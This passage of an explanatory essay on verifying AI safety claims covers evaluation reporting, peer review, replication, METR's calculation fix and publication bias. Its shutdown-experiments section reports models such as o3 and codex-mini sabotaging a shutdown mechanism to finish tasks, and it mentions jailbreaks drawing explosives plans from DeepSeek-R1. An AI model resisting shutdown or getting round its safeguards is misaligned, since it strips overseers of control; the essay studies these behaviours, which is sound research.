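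Scores also depended heavily on how the developer ran the model. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, after giving the model one attempt at each task. When it allowed several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. Because Meta had published its cybersecurity tests, other researchers could rerun some of them with better tools and prompting, and on one set they raised the success rate from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, so Meta's conclusion held, but the rerun was an undercutting defeater because it showed that Meta's original results didn't support that conclusion.

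*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes pre-mitigation tests, run on a model that refuses nothing, from post-mitigation tests, run on the model with its safeguards in place. The first estimates what an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards or stealing the weights, and the second measures whether the safeguards work. Either can mislead on its own. A model may refuse every dangerous request in testing and still be very dangerous to release as downloadable weights, because users can remove the refusals. Another may answer every such request but do little harm because its answers are too poor to be useful.

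As of March 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that developers rarely reported both:

- OpenAI did so for its o1 model, with scores and methods for each version.
- Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5 without stating how often it refused, and reported nothing on the safeguarded version.
- Google reported only safeguarded versions of Gemini 1.5, although customers could retrain some of those models on data of their choice and so remove the safeguards.
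- Meta gave one sentence on chemical and biological risks for Llama 3.1, which did not reveal which version it had tested.

Outside evaluators did not fill the gap, since they mostly tested the safeguarded versions that they could reach through an API.

The FAR.AI researchers tried to show what comparing models with and without safeguards would reveal. They had no access to unsafeguarded models, so they measured dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions too mild to trigger refusals, then rewrote the same questions as requests from someone who might be building a chemical weapon. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen et al., 2025) reports that o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75% on the questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other three models with fewer than 15%. GPT-4o therefore looked similar to o1 on knowledge but was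 far more willing to help. The researchers stress that their cut-offs, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, are arbitrary. A knowledge cut-off of 50% would have moved Claude into the more dangerous group.

Later reports answered these criticisms in part. In 2025, some companies added safeguards because they could not rule out danger, a conclusion that fits high test scores much better than "below the threshold" does. But their safety claims then depended on the safeguards, and Wan and colleagues found that few companies had published evidence on whether theirs worked. A year later, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the capability tests of Claude Mythos Preview still relied substantially on Anthropic's internal methods. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1 when FAR.AI published its summary in July 2025, but DeepSeek published one in a peer-reviewed journal two months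 later.

### What reviewers catch and miss

Reviewers usually see a manuscript, its supplement and whatever code or data the authors attach. They can ask for more analyses, missing details or weaker wording, and recommend rejection. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, almost every paper in 2021 had at least three reviewers, all unpaid. Authors had a week to respond to the first reviews.

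The NeurIPS organisers have twice measured how much a submission's outcome depends on who reviews it. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, an experiment they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021, in which the reviewers did not know that a second committee had the same paper.

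| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two complete reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other did not accept | about half | 50.6% |

(Cortes and Lawrence print the 2014 disagreement rate as 25.0%. Because they also print the counts, any reader can correct it.)

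Running the conference's review again would have replaced roughly half the accepted papers. Random selection would have replaced about 77% of them in 2021. Some of the disagreement is about taste and some is about borderline papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after correcting for harsh and lenient markers, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Using later citations as a rough measure of quality, they conclude that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. If so, readers can learn more from a rejection than from an acceptance.

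In 2021, reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. Among the papers that two committees reviewed independently, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three were flagged by both. Whether anyone looked into a paper's possible harms therefore depended largely on which reviewers it got.

Medical journals have directly tested how well reviewers detect errors. The *BMJ* inserted nine major and five minor mistakes into each of three papers and sent them to its reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper and found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major mistakes. Some of the reviewers had taken a training course, but it had little effect. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later pooled ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

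A reviewer who finds an average of 2.58 out of nine major errors has about a 29% chance of finding a given one. If three reviewers worked independently and were equally likely to find any error, all three would miss a given error about 36% of the time. Their silence would then be useful but weak evidence that the error is absent, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 to 1. In practice the ratio would be lower for subtle errors, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious ones.

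*Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites another study, in which 68% of reviewers failed to notice that a fictitious paper's results did not support its conclusions. Outside readers found the same fault in developers' reports, so three referees would not reliably catch it in a system card.

### The review of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1 appears to have been the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *Nature* published the paper in September 2025, along with the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. In response, the DeepSeek team toned down language that made the model sound human and added details about its training data and safety.

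The changes were partial. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still describes an "aha moment" in training, when the model began to write "wait" much more often. DeepSeek stated that it had trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as also admitting that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which the base model may have learned from indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not include such text on purpose, but readers cannot verify this because it released only the model's weights and samples of its data, not the full training set.

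The safety section was the larger gain. Guo and colleagues report testing R1 on public and in-house benchmarks, in several languages, and against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). They rate R1's safety as "moderate" on its own, comparable to a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and "superior" with a separate risk-control system. They acknowledge that a jailbreak can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability makes such plans more workable.

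DeepSeek had already trained R1 to be less harmful, so both figures describe a model with some safeguards. Neither shows what R1 could do if it refused nothing, so this is not quite the comparison FAR.AI had asked for. The more favourable figure also matters less for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads R1 can run it without the risk-control system.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, called the review "a very welcome precedent" and argued that the risks of these systems are very hard to judge without such openness. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* quotes another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who thought it premature to draw conclusions about what happens inside the models. Both views are compatible with what the review achieved. It drew out evidence that DeepSeek had not published, which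 left readers better able to argue about R1. It did not certify the model as safe, and it came too late to affect the release because the weights had been public since January.

### When reviewers cannot see the artefacts

The *BMJ*'s planted errors were all in the text, where a careful reader could find them, but even a careful reader cannot find an error in an unpublished prompt set. Suppose a paper reports that a model refused 94% of harmful requests and the authors withhold the requests. A reviewer can ask how many there were and who wrote them, but cannot discover that half were near-copies of one another. If the authors won't show them, the reviewer can only trust the figure or recommend rejection.

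As a compromise between the two, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS require authors to list every safety claim in a paper, state what they tested and under what conditions, and assign each claim to one of three disclosure tiers. Authors who can show less evidence must draw weaker conclusions. They illustrate the rule with an invented claim that a model stays below "medium uplift" on 2,400 in-house CBRN prompts.

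| Tier | When it applies | What the authors show | What the paper may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially raise the risk of harm | Prompts, code, rubrics and exact model version, to everyone | The model is below the threshold under the tested conditions |
| Controlled | Release would be dangerous, but confidential review is possible | The same material to a confidential panel; a summary and the reasons for redaction to everyone else | The same, subject to the panel's caveats |
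| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim and the reasons nobody else can review it | The developer ran such a test; no conclusion about the threshold |

In the example, the authors choose the controlled tier, and the panel finds the claim adequately supported, with caveats. Besides the missing agent software, the panel notes that the authors had not checked whether the model recognised that it was being tested. It also notes that the model that judged the answers disagreed with most human judges on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and that the authors had not included that error in their calculation. An 8% error rate would mean about 190 misjudged answers out of 2,400, which could change the result if the score was close to the threshold. Readers of the public summary would know to ask how close it was, which readers of an ordinary system card usually would not.

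The same paper could contain claims in other tiers. The hypothetical developer also reports that refusals on a public set of prompts rose from 71% to 94% after training, which anyone could check. It also mentions that 90 days of monitoring suggested no rise in incidents. Nobody outside the developer can review that claim, so it can serve as context but cannot justify the release.

The same rule applies to alarming claims. If a developer announces that its model has crossed a danger threshold but refuses to show anyone the evidence, it cannot present the claim as an established finding. The developer might still be right to delay the release as a precaution.

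### Objections to the three tiers

The most obvious objection is the amount of work. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect most authors to spend minutes on the new questions, and those making safety claims to spend several hours. Confidential review takes much longer, with the panel spending 40 to 60 hours on each paper, so they would begin with at most five papers a year. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021. If more than five papers needed the panel, the conference would reserve it for the most consequential claims and send the others to single reviewers or partner organisations.

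Authors might also game the tiers. They gain little by choosing "restricted", because they lose the conclusion they wanted. "Controlled" is more tempting, since it lets them keep nearly the full claim while hiding the prompts from hostile readers. The panel could therefore rule that material is safe to publish, and the conference could weaken the claim or reject the paper if the authors asked for secrecy in bad faith.

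Leaks and conflicts of interest are harder to rule out. The proposal would keep the material on a secure host, forbid local copies and log all access. Academics on the panel could not have taken money from a leading developer in the previous two years. The rule for evaluation organisations is looser and requires only that no single developer provide most of their funding. A group that drew a third of its income from each of three developers would therefore qualify.

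The strongest objection is that developers can publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks, and that regulators notice the difference. This is true of new training methods but much less so of the claims that accompany a product launch, which developers put in system cards and almost never send to a conference. A NeurIPS rule would affect those claims only if regulators or customers began to ask for reviewed evidence.

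### Criticism after publication

Even a well-reviewed paper can turn out to be wrong. A journal can print a correction years later, but machine-learning conferences have no regular procedure for correcting papers after the proceedings are published. In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer, Joshua Kazdan and colleagues proposed that conferences set up a "refutations and critiques" track, where work challenging earlier papers could be reviewed and published like any other paper. In Longino's terms, the track would provide a venue for criticism and some pressure towards uptake, since the original authors' peers would see the criticism under the conference's name.

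NeurIPS accepted the proposal for a refutations track as an oral presentation in its position paper track, which recognised the argument but did not commit the conference to adopting it. In 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues still described the refutations track as a proposal. They consider their own standards complementary to it, because if readers can check claims at publication, fewer should need refuting later. A refutations track would also depend on something like those standards, because critics who had never seen the prompts behind a score would have little to submit against it.

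## How replication confirms or overturns a result

A referee can judge only what the authors wrote, but replication can show that a result does not recur, even when the paper is well written. Replication takes far more work than review, and people often argue about its outcome as much as they did about the original study.

### What the second team needs from the first

The second team first decides which claim it is testing and what result would count against it. It then recreates the original conditions. For an experiment on people, it needs the instructions, the materials, and the rules for recruiting and excluding participants. For a test of an AI model, it needs the original artefacts. It also fixes its sample size and method of analysis before it sees any data, so it can't adjust them to get the answer it expects.

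A team that reuses all the original materials also repeats any mistakes in them, so rerunning a faulty scoring program will confirm the same wrong score. Writing a new program would expose the fault, but a different score might then come from a fault in the new program. Careful replicators therefore first try to reproduce the original result with the original materials, then change one thing at a time.

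Some changes to the original study are unavoidable in a replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives the example of a 2009 American study of political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could show participants Obama, the current president or the leader of their own country. Each choice depends on an assumption about why the original result occurred, which critics may later dispute.

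### What a failed replication can show

If the second team doesn't find the effect, the original finding may have been false. But it may also have been true under conditions that have since changed, or the second team may have repeated the study badly or on too few people.

Suppose a study reports a correlation of 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A second team recruits 164 people, which gives it a 90% chance of a statistically significant result if the true correlation is 0.25, and finds no significant correlation. The chance of failing to find a significant positive correlation is 97.5% if there is no real effect and 10% if the true correlation is 0.25. The likelihood ratio is therefore almost 10 to 1 in favour of no effect.

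Original studies often overstate real effects, though. If the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with 164 people would miss it about 75% of the time, and that failure would favour "no effect" over a correlation of 0.10 by only 1.3 to 1. A replication would need about 1,050 people to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect. A failed replication can thus be good evidence that an effect is smaller than originally reported but almost no evidence that it doesn't exist.

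A second team that fails to replicate a result can rule out a poor repeat by showing that its procedure detects an effect everyone agrees is there. It can test whether a changed condition explains the failure by restoring the old condition and seeing whether the result returns. Both checks are much easier with the original materials. If the original authors withhold them, they can blame any failed replication on the second team's mistakes, and that claim is hard to disprove.

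AI tests can use large samples because running a model a thousand times is cheap compared with recruiting people for something like the 2025 laboratory trial. Researchers can therefore measure a model's response to one prompt very precisely, but the result may not hold when the prompt is worded differently.

### Measured replication rates

Three large projects have each repeated many published studies. The Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists, reported the first in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). Camerer, Dreber and colleagues reported the second in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018). The most recent is SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research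 Credibility* (2026).

| Project | What the researchers repeated | Significant result in the original direction | Size of the new effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration, 2015 | 100 psychology studies from 2008 | 36% | About half the original |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2018 | 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* | 62% | About half the original |
| SCORE, 2026 | 164 papers from 54 journals, 2009–2018 | 49% | About two-fifths of the original |

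Tim Parker, a biologist not involved in SCORE, told The New York Times (2026) that its low rate was consistent with earlier, smaller studies.

The SCORE rate has a 95% confidence interval from 43.8% to 54.7%, but it varies more with the definition of success than with sampling error. The researchers applied 13 measures of success, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure came from pooling the new data with the original data, so the original result was partly used as evidence for itself. On the usual measure, about 40% of the papers showed no significant effect the second time, and about 10% showed a significant effect in a different direction.

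The typical SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, so small samples are not the main explanation for the failed replications. The researchers repeated only positive findings, and any set of positive findings includes some helped by chance, so they expected some decline in effect size even if nobody had made a mistake. They completed replications for only 164 of 1,500 eligible papers, and which ones they completed depended partly on feasibility.

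The replication rates from these projects are useful mainly as a warning against trusting a result just because it was published. A reader who knows only that a respected journal published a positive social science finding should give it roughly even odds of replicating. The projects studied people, so their rates do not imply that half the claims in system cards are false.

### Whether failed replications change minds

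Researchers mostly keep citing findings that have failed to replicate. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), Paul von Hippel tracked citations to 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate. A failed replication reduced later citations by 5–9% compared with a successful one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found that only 12% of citations made after a failed replication acknowledged the failure.

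Citations are an imperfect guide to belief, since an author may cite a study out of habit or to criticize it. For *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021), McDiarmid, Tullett and colleagues asked psychologists for their views before and after four large replication projects. The psychologists moved towards the new results about as much as they had predicted, but less than Bayesian updating would imply for someone who trusted the replications. People who see a replication seem to take it seriously, but most authors who use the original finding either don't see the replication or don't mention it.

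Scientists disagree about whether a wave of failed replications shows a discipline correcting itself. Bruce Alberts and colleagues argue in *Self-correction in science at work* (2015) that when scientists find and fix a flaw, they show that science's safeguards are working. On this view, failed replications are good news because scientists organised them and published the embarrassing results. John Ioannidis had already argued in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012) that correction does not happen by default. Where nobody attempts a replication, false findings go unchallenged, and he thinks such findings may make up most of the evidence in some fields.

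Both could be right, because Alberts and colleagues are counting the errors that scientists have caught, while Ioannidis is worried about the ones nobody has looked for. The citation studies support Ioannidis, because they suggest that even a public failure is often ignored. The slow pace of correction also supports him. SCORE published its results in 2026 on papers published from 2009 to 2018. A correction that took that long would be of little use for an AI model, which its developer may replace within months.

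### The shutdown experiments

AI researchers can sometimes move much faster. In 2025 two teams argued over an alarming result largely by rerunning the experiment. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models simple maths problems and told them partway through that the computer they were running on would shut down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) describe this result and more than a hundred follow-up experiments in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*.

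One possible explanation was that o3 had some drive to survive. Commenters suggested instead that the models were following Palisade's instruction to finish the problems, which they could not do if they were shut down. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied in every run, but three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the script. The researchers then told the models to allow shutdown even if they had not completed the task. Sabotage became less common, but codex-mini, an OpenAI coding model, still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs.

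Palisade's own tests of the survival explanation gave mixed results. Changing "yourself" to "the machine" reduced sabotage by o3 but not by other models. Warning the models that they would never run again increased sabotage in every model tested, although Schlatter and colleagues thought the models probably recognised such a strange warning as fiction.

Meanwhile, Google DeepMind researchers were running their own version, which *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes. They had started before Palisade shared its code, so they rebuilt the environment from Palisade's published transcripts. They also changed the scoring. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, whereas DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, the step that would trigger the shutdown. If a model looked at a file first, DeepMind counted the run as a failure,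 even if the model then complied.

The DeepMind team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
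| Shut down only after finishing the maths | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. With no failures in 500 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The DeepMind team concluded that the models had resisted because their instructions were ambiguous and they were trying to finish what looked like the main task.

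When told to allow shutdown, Gemini complied every time in Palisade's tests but only 84% of the time in DeepMind's. The new scoring probably accounts for much of this difference, because the two teams defined resistance differently. The lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that DeepMind found Gemini more resistant.

DeepMind also checked that it had repeated the experiment correctly. In its tests, Palisade's original instructions produced strong resistance, and DeepMind's own instructions eliminated it. Palisade's clearer prompts reduced resistance less than DeepMind's wording did, consistent with what Palisade had reported. The teams therefore disagreed much less about how the models behaved than about why.

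A commenter on Palisade's report reran its code with a prompt that described the task as a game in which a model notified of shutdown could score points only by allowing it. Neither o3 nor o4-mini avoided shutdown in any run, and codex-mini did so once in 100 runs. The commenter had refined the prompt using two of the models and had also clarified other confusing parts of the task, so this test doesn't show which change made the difference.

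Palisade followed up in September 2025 with a study of at least thirteen models, counting a model as resisting if it answered further questions after the point of shutdown. Palisade concluded that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be difficult to eliminate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that the evidence suggests some leading systems already resist in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim about current systems from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown when resisting would lead to catastrophe.

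Palisade's basic observation still holds after the exchange. Some models do disable a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, and an instruction that seems clear to a person may not stop them. The survival explanation is now much weaker. DeepMind's results undercut it, because ambiguous instructions could produce the same behaviour in a model with no wish to survive. DeepMind allowed that the models might still have a mild preference for survival, too small to measure in an environment where wording mattered so much. One of the Palisade researchers has since agreed that the behaviour comes more from a drive to complete tasks than from a general motive to survive.

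Another commenter thought DeepMind had missed the point. Safety researchers have long argued that an AI system would resist shutdown even if it didn't care about surviving, because being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal. On this view, a model that disables a script to finish its maths has acted on that reasoning, and a firmer instruction only outweighs it. A member of the DeepMind team replied that protecting the current task is different from a general habit of self-preservation learned in training, and that the results gave no additional evidence of such a habit. Rerunning the same experiment is unlikely to settle this, because both accounts predict what the models did.

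The exchange depended on what each side had made public. DeepMind needed Palisade's transcripts to build its version and Palisade's prompts to compare the wording, and the commenter needed the code. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a later one-week project that tried to replicate the whole set-up. Replication also required access to the models, which OpenAI and Google offered to outsiders.

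DeepMind could read Gemini's reasoning and found that, in 33% of the runs where Gemini did not comply immediately, the reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. When Gemini was instructed in advance to comply, it failed less often, but 89% of the remaining failures included this speculation. Nobody outside OpenAI could make the same check on o3, the model behind the figure of 79 in 100, because OpenAI withheld the reasoning that o3 writes before it acts.

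### METR's correction to its time horizons

A published result can also be wrong because of an error in the calculation, which someone can fix without collecting any new data. METR estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that it can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR runs the model on about 230 tasks and fits this curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

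Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the code had also penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models pass most of the tasks, so their curves fall to 50% near the longest tasks in the test suite, where there is little data. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which made these models' horizons too long. For weak models, the error tended to make the horizon too short. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

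The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* dates the correction to 3 March 2026. METR has not said, in the log or its own longer explanation, who found the mistake or how, so either a member of staff or an outsider may have noticed it first.

An outsider could have done so, because METR publishes its analysis code and raw results. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis that used them, found that four growth curves fit the results equally well but give very different forecasts. People working with METR pointed out in the comments that the author had overlooked older data, and the author reran the analysis and withdrew a claim about how METR calculates horizons at 80% reliability. The discussion concerned other modelling choices, not the penalty, so it is evidence of what open data allows but not of how METR found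 its error.

Outsiders can redo METR's calculation, but they can't fully repeat its experiment, because about 85% of the tasks are private. Keeping them private stops developers from training on the answers, which could inflate a model's result. Without the public tasks, the horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. This was mostly because the model had done so well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks and suspects that the drop merely shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

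The correction was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already reported, which was often a factor of two in either direction. But the error made recent models look more capable than the data justified, and because it was systematic, more runs on the same tasks would not have removed it.

### Independent checks in alignment papers

Research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, seems to be rarely checked independently before publication. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The 95% interval for the true share of papers that do is 0 to 27.8%. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in substance, but only one met the pilot's standard for transparency.

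Navaie coded every paper alone and treats the figures as indicative. The registered plan calls for at least 30 papers and two coders. Even so, Navaie argues that the interval's upper limit is low enough to show that independent verification "cannot be common" in the field. That seems a little strong, since the interval includes rates above one paper in four.

The measure may also understate how much checking happens, because a new paper can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to run. Palisade's first report would have scored zero, although DeepMind was already rerunning the experiment. The pilot is better evidence that authors rarely arrange a check before publishing than that nobody checks their work later.

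### What makes a test impossible to repeat

Developers withdraw old models and change others without renaming them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan criticized OpenAI in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) for giving users three days' notice before withdrawing Codex, a coding model used in about a hundred papers. OpenAI then offered researchers continued access. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023). The March version correctly sorted prime from composite numbers 84% of the time, and the June version 51%. A researcher who repeated the March test in June without knowing that the model had changed might have concluded that the first result was false.

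Most outside researchers can't try to replicate a result from an unreleased model until the developer releases it. METR can test some unreleased models earlier, under access controls agreed with the developer. By the time of release, the developer may have trained the model further, so a different result could reflect the extra training rather than an error in the first test.

Private test sets prevent replication even when the model is available. A second team can write its own questions on the same subject, and a similar result would considerably strengthen the original claim. A different result would settle little, because the developer can say the new questions were easier, harder or irrelevant.

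Claims about dangerous abilities are hard for outsiders to check because they usually can't switch off a model's safeguards. If the public version of a model fails to give dangerous help, an outsider can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards blocked the answer. FAR.AI's researchers had to work around this problem.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

A researcher who cannot repeat a test on a closed model can try it on one with downloadable weights. The downloaded file doesn't change or disappear, so others can run exactly the same model. Users can also remove the model's refusals and read all the reasoning it writes. This makes open-weight models well suited to checking the test itself. If rewording a prompt makes a supposed sign of scheming vanish in several open models, the prompt is suspect wherever a developer has used it.

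Outsiders can also use an open model to test claims about what models can do. If it completes a hacking task without special help, then the claim that no current model can do so is false, and anyone who claims that a stronger closed model can't do it needs a good explanation. If the open model fails, outsiders learn much less, because a weaker model would be expected to fail whether or not the stronger one has the ability.

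Testing a substitute model provides even weaker evidence when the claim is about how a particular model behaves. Suppose someone couldn't run Palisade's test on o3 and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. With the instruction to allow shutdown, they would have found no resistance and missed o3's. An open-weight model could have misled them just as badly, since its developer would also have trained it differently from o3.

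## What selective publication does to the body of evidence

Selective publication means publishing results at different rates depending on what they show. It can mislead readers even if each published result holds up when replicated, because the results that would have balanced them are missing. Suppose a developer tests its model against twenty kinds of attack and publishes only the results for the three that the model resisted. All three results are true and will replicate, but a reader who sees nothing else will think the model is much safer than it is.

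### How a false claim gains support

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) calculates how much selective publication it takes for scientists to accept a false claim. In its mathematical model, teams test the same claim one after another, with positive results counting for it and negative results against it.

Suppose the claim is false and each test has a 5% chance of supporting it by mistake. Out of 100 tests, about five will be positive and 95 negative. If the teams publish everything, 5% of the published results are positive. If they publish all five positive results but only one in twenty of the negative ones, readers will see about five of each. The general formula for the positive share of published results is:

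α / (α + r(1 − α))

Here α is the false-positive rate and r is the share of negative results that teams publish, if they publish every positive one.

Nissen and colleagues assume that readers update by Bayes' rule without allowing for selective publication. If the tests give a positive result for 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones, such a reader will treat each positive paper as evidence of 80/5, or 16 to 1, for the claim, and each negative paper as evidence of 95/20, or 4.75 to 1, against it. It takes about 1.8 negative papers to cancel one positive paper (ln 16 / ln 4.75 = 1.78).

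With five positive papers in print, readers need about 8.9 negative ones to end up where they started. That is 9.4% of the 95 negative results:

5 × ln 16 = 95r × ln 4.75, so r ≈ 0.094

Below that rate, each new paper on average pushes readers towards the false claim, and more research makes the mistake worse.

| Share of negative results published (r) | Published results that are positive | Average effect of one paper on the odds that the claim is true |
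|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Multiplied by 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 21% | Multiplied by 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 34% | Multiplied by 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 51% | Multiplied by 1.94 |

A reader who knew r would draw a very different conclusion from the same papers. Suppose r is 0.05 and ten papers appear, five on each side. A reader who starts out undecided and ignores the selection will put the odds at about 430 to 1 in favour of the claim. Allowing for the selection changes the odds to millions to one against, because teams testing a true claim would have published about 80 positive papers for every negative one. But Nissen and colleagues point out that researchers can rarely estimate r accurately.

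Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't help when teams publish so few of their negative results, because the extra papers have passed through the same selection. The share of negative results that teams need to publish also rises quickly if the tests are worse than readers think. If the tests support a false claim 25% of the time, but readers believe the rate is 5%, teams have to publish about 59% of their negative results to keep readers from drifting toward believing the claim.

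For a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a false positive is a test that misses an ability the model has. Some safety tests probably make this error much more than 5% of the time. For a claim that the model has the ability, a false positive is a false alarm. The calculation is the same in both cases, so a campaign group that circulates only frightening results can mislead its readers as badly as a company that publishes only reassuring ones.

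The simple version of the model leaves out some protection against false claims. Once most people believe a claim, a result against it becomes interesting and easier to publish. The first papers on whether symmetrical animals are more attractive or mate more successfully all reported strong associations, and negative findings became more common later. When Nissen and colleagues let the chance of publishing a negative result rise with belief in the claim, scientists in their model accepted far fewer false claims. But this only works if somebody who would like to publish a negative result can run the test. If only the developer can test an AI model without its safeguards, no outsider can produce a negative result.

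### Misleading people with genuine results

Selection of this kind can be unintentional. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) examines the effects of deliberate selection. Its example is the American tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet emphasising research that favoured smoking. The industry promoted helpful studies by independent scientists, and also funded its own studies and published the favourable ones.

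Weatherall and colleagues simulated both methods. In the simulations, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often, and share their results. Policymakers begin by doubting the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who passes on only the results in which the new treatment did badly. Under many conditions, the scientists settled on the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite, even though nobody had faked a result or run a bad study.

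Smaller studies give the propagandist more unlucky results to publish. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, fewer than half the patients will benefit in 26% of ten-patient trials, about 13% of 100-patient trials and fewer than 0.1% of 1,000-patient trials. A propagandist who has funding for 1,000 patients would therefore do best to split them into the smallest trials possible. At the extreme, it could run 1,000 one-patient trials and publish only the 450 or so failures, making it appear that the treatment never worked.

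Adding independent scientists always helped the policymakers when the propagandist had to run its own trials. When the propagandist could only pass on other people's work, adding scientists did not always help, because a larger community often gave it more unlucky results to choose from, while each policymaker still listened to the same few scientists. Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result from each side every round. This slowed the policymakers' acceptance of the better treatment.

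The simulated policymakers are more trusting than most real ones. They never ask why one source always reports bad results for the new treatment. They can also count the same result twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues prevented this, the propagandist had less influence. The simulations show that the method can work, and the evidence that the tobacco industry used it comes from historians.

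A chatbot test can be even smaller than a trial with ten patients. It can consist of a single prompt, which the same model may answer differently the next time. A company and its critics could each fill a report with genuine transcripts that supported opposite conclusions. Readers can interpret Palisade's 79 sabotaged shutdowns because Palisade also reported the 21 runs without sabotage.

### What hidden drug trials showed

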